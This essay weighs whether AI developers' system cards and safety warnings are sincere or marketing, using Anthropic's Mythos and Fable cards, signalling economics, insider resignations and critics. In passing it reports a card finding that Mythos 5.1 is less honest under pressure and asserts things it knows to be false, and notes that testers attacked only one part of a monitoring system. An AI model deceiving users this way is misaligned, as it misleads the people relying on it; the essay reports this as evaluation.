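In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic committed to publishing key information about its tests. It said it wanted to advance public discussion of how to regulate frontier models and to let outsiders examine its actions. A year earlier, Amodei had told the British government's AI Safety Summit that such frameworks were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. OpenAI states a more modest aim in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, where it promises to publish test results to make the public more aware of what frontier AI can do.

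Anthropic then lobbied for system cards to be required by law. In July 2025 it proposed that the largest developers should have to publish one with each new model, and two months later it endorsed SB 53. It argued that without such a law, companies might cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete. This could be a responsible company trying to stop others from undercutting it, or a company that already writes long cards trying to make competitors pay for them too.

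The Mythos Preview card also contains a direct appeal. In a passage quoted by CMS, Anthropic writes that "we find it alarming that the world looks on track" to develop superhuman systems quickly without stronger ways of ensuring safety "across the industry as a whole". Industry-wide measures would bind Anthropic's competitors too, so Anthropic is arguing for a policy here, although this isn't one of the card's stated purposes.

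Developers also use their test results when they talk to governments. In its March 2025 response to the White House consultation on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become worryingly better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It used this finding to argue that the government should build up its own ability to test models. The model's system card, published a few weeks earlier, covers the same kind of tests, but Anthropic's lobbyists would have had the findings even if the company had not published a card.

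Private briefings and money are probably easier and more important ways for developers to influence policy than system cards. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want roughly the same thing, and that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. Anthropic and the US Treasury both wanted to avoid a wave of attacks on banks, so a warning was somewhat informative even without supporting evidence. Their interests were further apart on whether Fable 5 was safe to sell.

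A costly signal is an action that an honest party can afford and a dishonest one can't. Michael Spence's 1973 example was education, which can show employers that a worker is able if studying is easier for able people. The expense alone proves nothing, because the signal must cost the pretender more. For a developer with an alarming model, the condition is:

**cost to an honest developer < gain from being believed < cost to an exaggerator**

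Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argued that withholding Mythos Preview was costly for Anthropic and so showed that the company was serious. *Against Credulous AI Hype* objects that a company loses little by holding back a model it can't yet sell. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, show why the objection is reasonable.

| | Model as dangerous as claimed | Ordinary model |
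|---|---|---|
| Sales lost by withholding it | 500 | 150 |
| Expected damage and lawsuits avoided | 400 | 0 |
| Net cost of withholding | 100 | 150 |
| Gain from being believed | 300 | 300 |
| Profit from withholding | 200 | 150 |

Both developers gain more from withholding than it costs them, so an official can't use that decision to tell which one is honest. If outsiders have an 80% chance of exposing an exaggeration, and exposure costs the company $400 million in lost trust, the exaggerator's expected cost rises by $320 million to $470 million. That is more than it gains, so only the honest developer still has a reason to withhold. With these numbers, exaggeration becomes unprofitable once the chance of exposure passes 37.5%.

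Khlaaf's complaint is about this chance. Exaggeration is safer when a model is withheld, because outsiders can't test it as easily. But Anthropic's partners and British government testers had the model, and the digital fingerprints Anthropic published would let outsiders check its unreleased findings later. One commenter under the forum essay pointed out that lying about flaws in every major operating system would be a strange ploy, since the company would soon be found out. That reasoning applies to flaws in real software, but not to Anthropic's confidential evidence about its own research.

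A restricted release can also be good for business, whether or not Anthropic planned it that way. Central bankers asked for the model by name, and the ESRB wanted access for Europe. But the timing of the wider release is better evidence that Anthropic wanted more than excitement. After OpenAI put the comparable GPT-5.5 on sale, Anthropic withheld general access to a Mythos-class model for another 47 days, until it had new safeguards. If it had wanted only excitement, it would have had good reason to release the model sooner, though a shortage of computing power could also explain the delay.

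### Publishing one's own faults

Businesses seldom write at length about their products' flaws. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure" than its recent models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A bank choosing a model for customer service would care about that, and the admission has no obvious use in lobbying.

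Anthropic's changes after publication also tend to weaken its claims. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. The first version had therefore been too reassuring, and the company said so in a changelog that few people would read.

Anthropic's June card disclosed hidden limits on Fable 5's help with rival AI systems. Users could not easily have detected these limits otherwise. The disclosure caused an outcry, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the limits, some to do with safety and some with competition. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, was more critical. He wrote that if the aim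 was to slow down AI that improves itself, the leading developer should stop using its own model for that work and let everyone else have it. This passage of the card was unusually honest about a policy that also protected Anthropic from competitors.

California now requires some disclosure, so disclosure is weaker evidence of a developer's good intentions than it used to be. Disclosing more than the law requires is still some evidence of them, although admitting a few faults can also make the rest of a document more persuasive.

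Critics have benefited from this material. *Against Credulous AI Hype* uses Anthropic's own numbers to point out that Mythos Preview's success rate in the Firefox test fell from 72% to 4.4% without the two dominant flaws. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by the security writer Davi Ottenheimer, observes that the card never says the model found "thousands" of flaws. The card uses that word once, about transcripts, and the figure comes from the launch announcement and the technical blog post. Ottenheimer takes this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is also a reason to distinguish between its documents. Anthropic left its most frightening number out of the card, which is some evidence that it didn't write the card to frighten people.

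### What people inside the companies say

David Robinson was unusually well placed to see whether developers write system cards to influence policy. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), was responsible for the safety reports behind 12 launches. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. He resigned at the start of October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*.

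Robinson wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" it was not taking enough care (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny (2026), *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*).

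IT之家's *原OpenAI安全负责人戴维·罗宾逊“炮轰”老东家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview, says Robinson was troubled that OpenAI kept issuing warnings and then trained and deployed the models it had warned about. In the passages that the press quoted, he doesn't accuse the company of inventing dangers to impress regulators. If he is right, the warnings were sincere, at least among the people who wrote them, but had too little effect on the company itself, which should worry a regulator more than exaggeration would.

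OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. There was some evidence for this, because that same week it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests. A developer gives up much more by shelving a launch than by writing a paragraph in a system card.

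Earlier testimony also suggests that companies sometimes prefer to publish less alarming material. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings" over what the company considered appropriate to publish. He described a chilling effect on research about the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine, and Kokotajlo was talking about research papers, not system cards. At Anthropic, Drake Thomas remembered that early drafts of one warning in the Mythos Preview card were blunter than the published text. Neither account fits the idea that lobbyists make safety documents more alarming.

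People who leave AI companies have interests too. Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted anyone who resigns from one for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold.

### What evidence would settle it?

| Observation | Which reading it favours | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Launch material is more alarming than the card | Marketing, for the launch material | True of Mythos Preview |
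| Developer publishes faults that outsiders could hardly have found | Sincerity | Anthropic did so in June |
| Developer keeps a model off the market after a rival sells a similar one | Sincerity | Anthropic did so for 47 days, but may have lacked computing power |
| Warnings grow before a company raises money and fade afterwards | Marketing | Unknown; a fair test needs cards from after Anthropic's share sale |
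| Developer supports rules that cost it more than its rivals | Sincerity | Mixed; Anthropic backed duties it largely met already |
| Internal messages show staff choosing words for their effect on investors or officials | Marketing | None public |

The last kind of evidence would be the most persuasive, and it might come out in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the company's safety assurances, so the state can ask for internal documents about how staff wrote those assurances.

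Some versions of the marketing charge are hard to test. In February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its safety framework, Khlaaf said in remarks reposted by the AI Now Institute that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show it was "open for business". In April she said that withholding a model served the company's safety-first image. Both could be true, since companies change their pitch. But if marketing can explain both restraint and the lack of it, the charge needs other evidence.

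### A self-serving claim can be true

Even if Anthropic published everything about Mythos Preview to raise its share price, the flaws the model found would still exist. By late May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of its more serious findings, and Ottenheimer reports that 90.6% were real. This partly answers Khlaaf's question about false alarms, but Ottenheimer stresses that the rate applies only to the findings people checked, not to all 23,019.

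A sincere warning can also be wrong. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics now cite GPT-2 as the first "too dangerous to release" stunt. Mowshowitz thinks the model was harmless but the worry was reasonable, since OpenAI did not know what effect the model would have.

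The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, saying people should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves". He cites early tests suggesting that Mythos was little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, but the British government's tests did not support that. Critics can have commercial interests too. The forum essay cites the security company AISLE's doubts about Mythos as independent, but AISLE makes its own AI system for finding flaws.

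Casey Newton's position is more useful to officials. In the subtitle of *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026), he calls the leading developers "lousy messengers on AI safety" but says it would be foolish to ignore them. Anthropic's motives matter little when it reports software flaws that suppliers can confirm, but much more when it rates a risk as "very low", because that rating rests on the company's own judgement.
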